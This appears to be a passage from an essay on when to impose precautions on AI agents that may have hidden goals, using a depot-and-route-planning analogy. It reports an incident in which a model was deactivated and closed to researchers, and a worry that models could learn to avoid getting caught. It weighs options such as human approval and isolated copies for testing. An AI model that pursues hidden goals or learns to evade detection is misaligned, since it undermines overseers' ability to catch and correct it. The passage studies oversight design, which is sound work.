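The depot's loss from a precaution can vary too. The depot loses little by forcing the agent to take the shorter road if the agent has erred, but a more capable agent's strange routes are more often the best ones, so overruling it leads to greater losses. If the depot loses 10 instead of 1 by overruling the agent, the threshold is again 20%. The rule also ignores the harm that errors can do. An agent that wants exactly what the depot wants could still cause a disaster by accident, and a precaution designed only to detect hidden goals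 would not prevent it.

The rule has another problem when the stakes are very large. If ignoring a hidden goal would do a million times as much harm as taking the precaution, the precaution is justified even when the chance of a hidden goal is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The rule would then recommend the precaution almost regardless of the evidence, so it becomes more important to ask whether the precaution works and what else it might do.

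Some precautions block access to evidence that could show whether an agent made an error or pursued a goal the observer does not know. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model most responsible and closed it to researchers, so METR could not question it or rerun it under different conditions. One reader also worried that future models would learn to expect being shut away for misbehaving, which would give them more reason to avoid getting caught.

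There are many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a system. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions accepting a less useful system in exchange for closer monitoring, and giving safety teams more staff and computing power after an incident. The depot could let the agent keep planning routes but have a person approve the ones that seem strange. It could also keep a copy of the agent, disconnected from the live system, for investigators to test.
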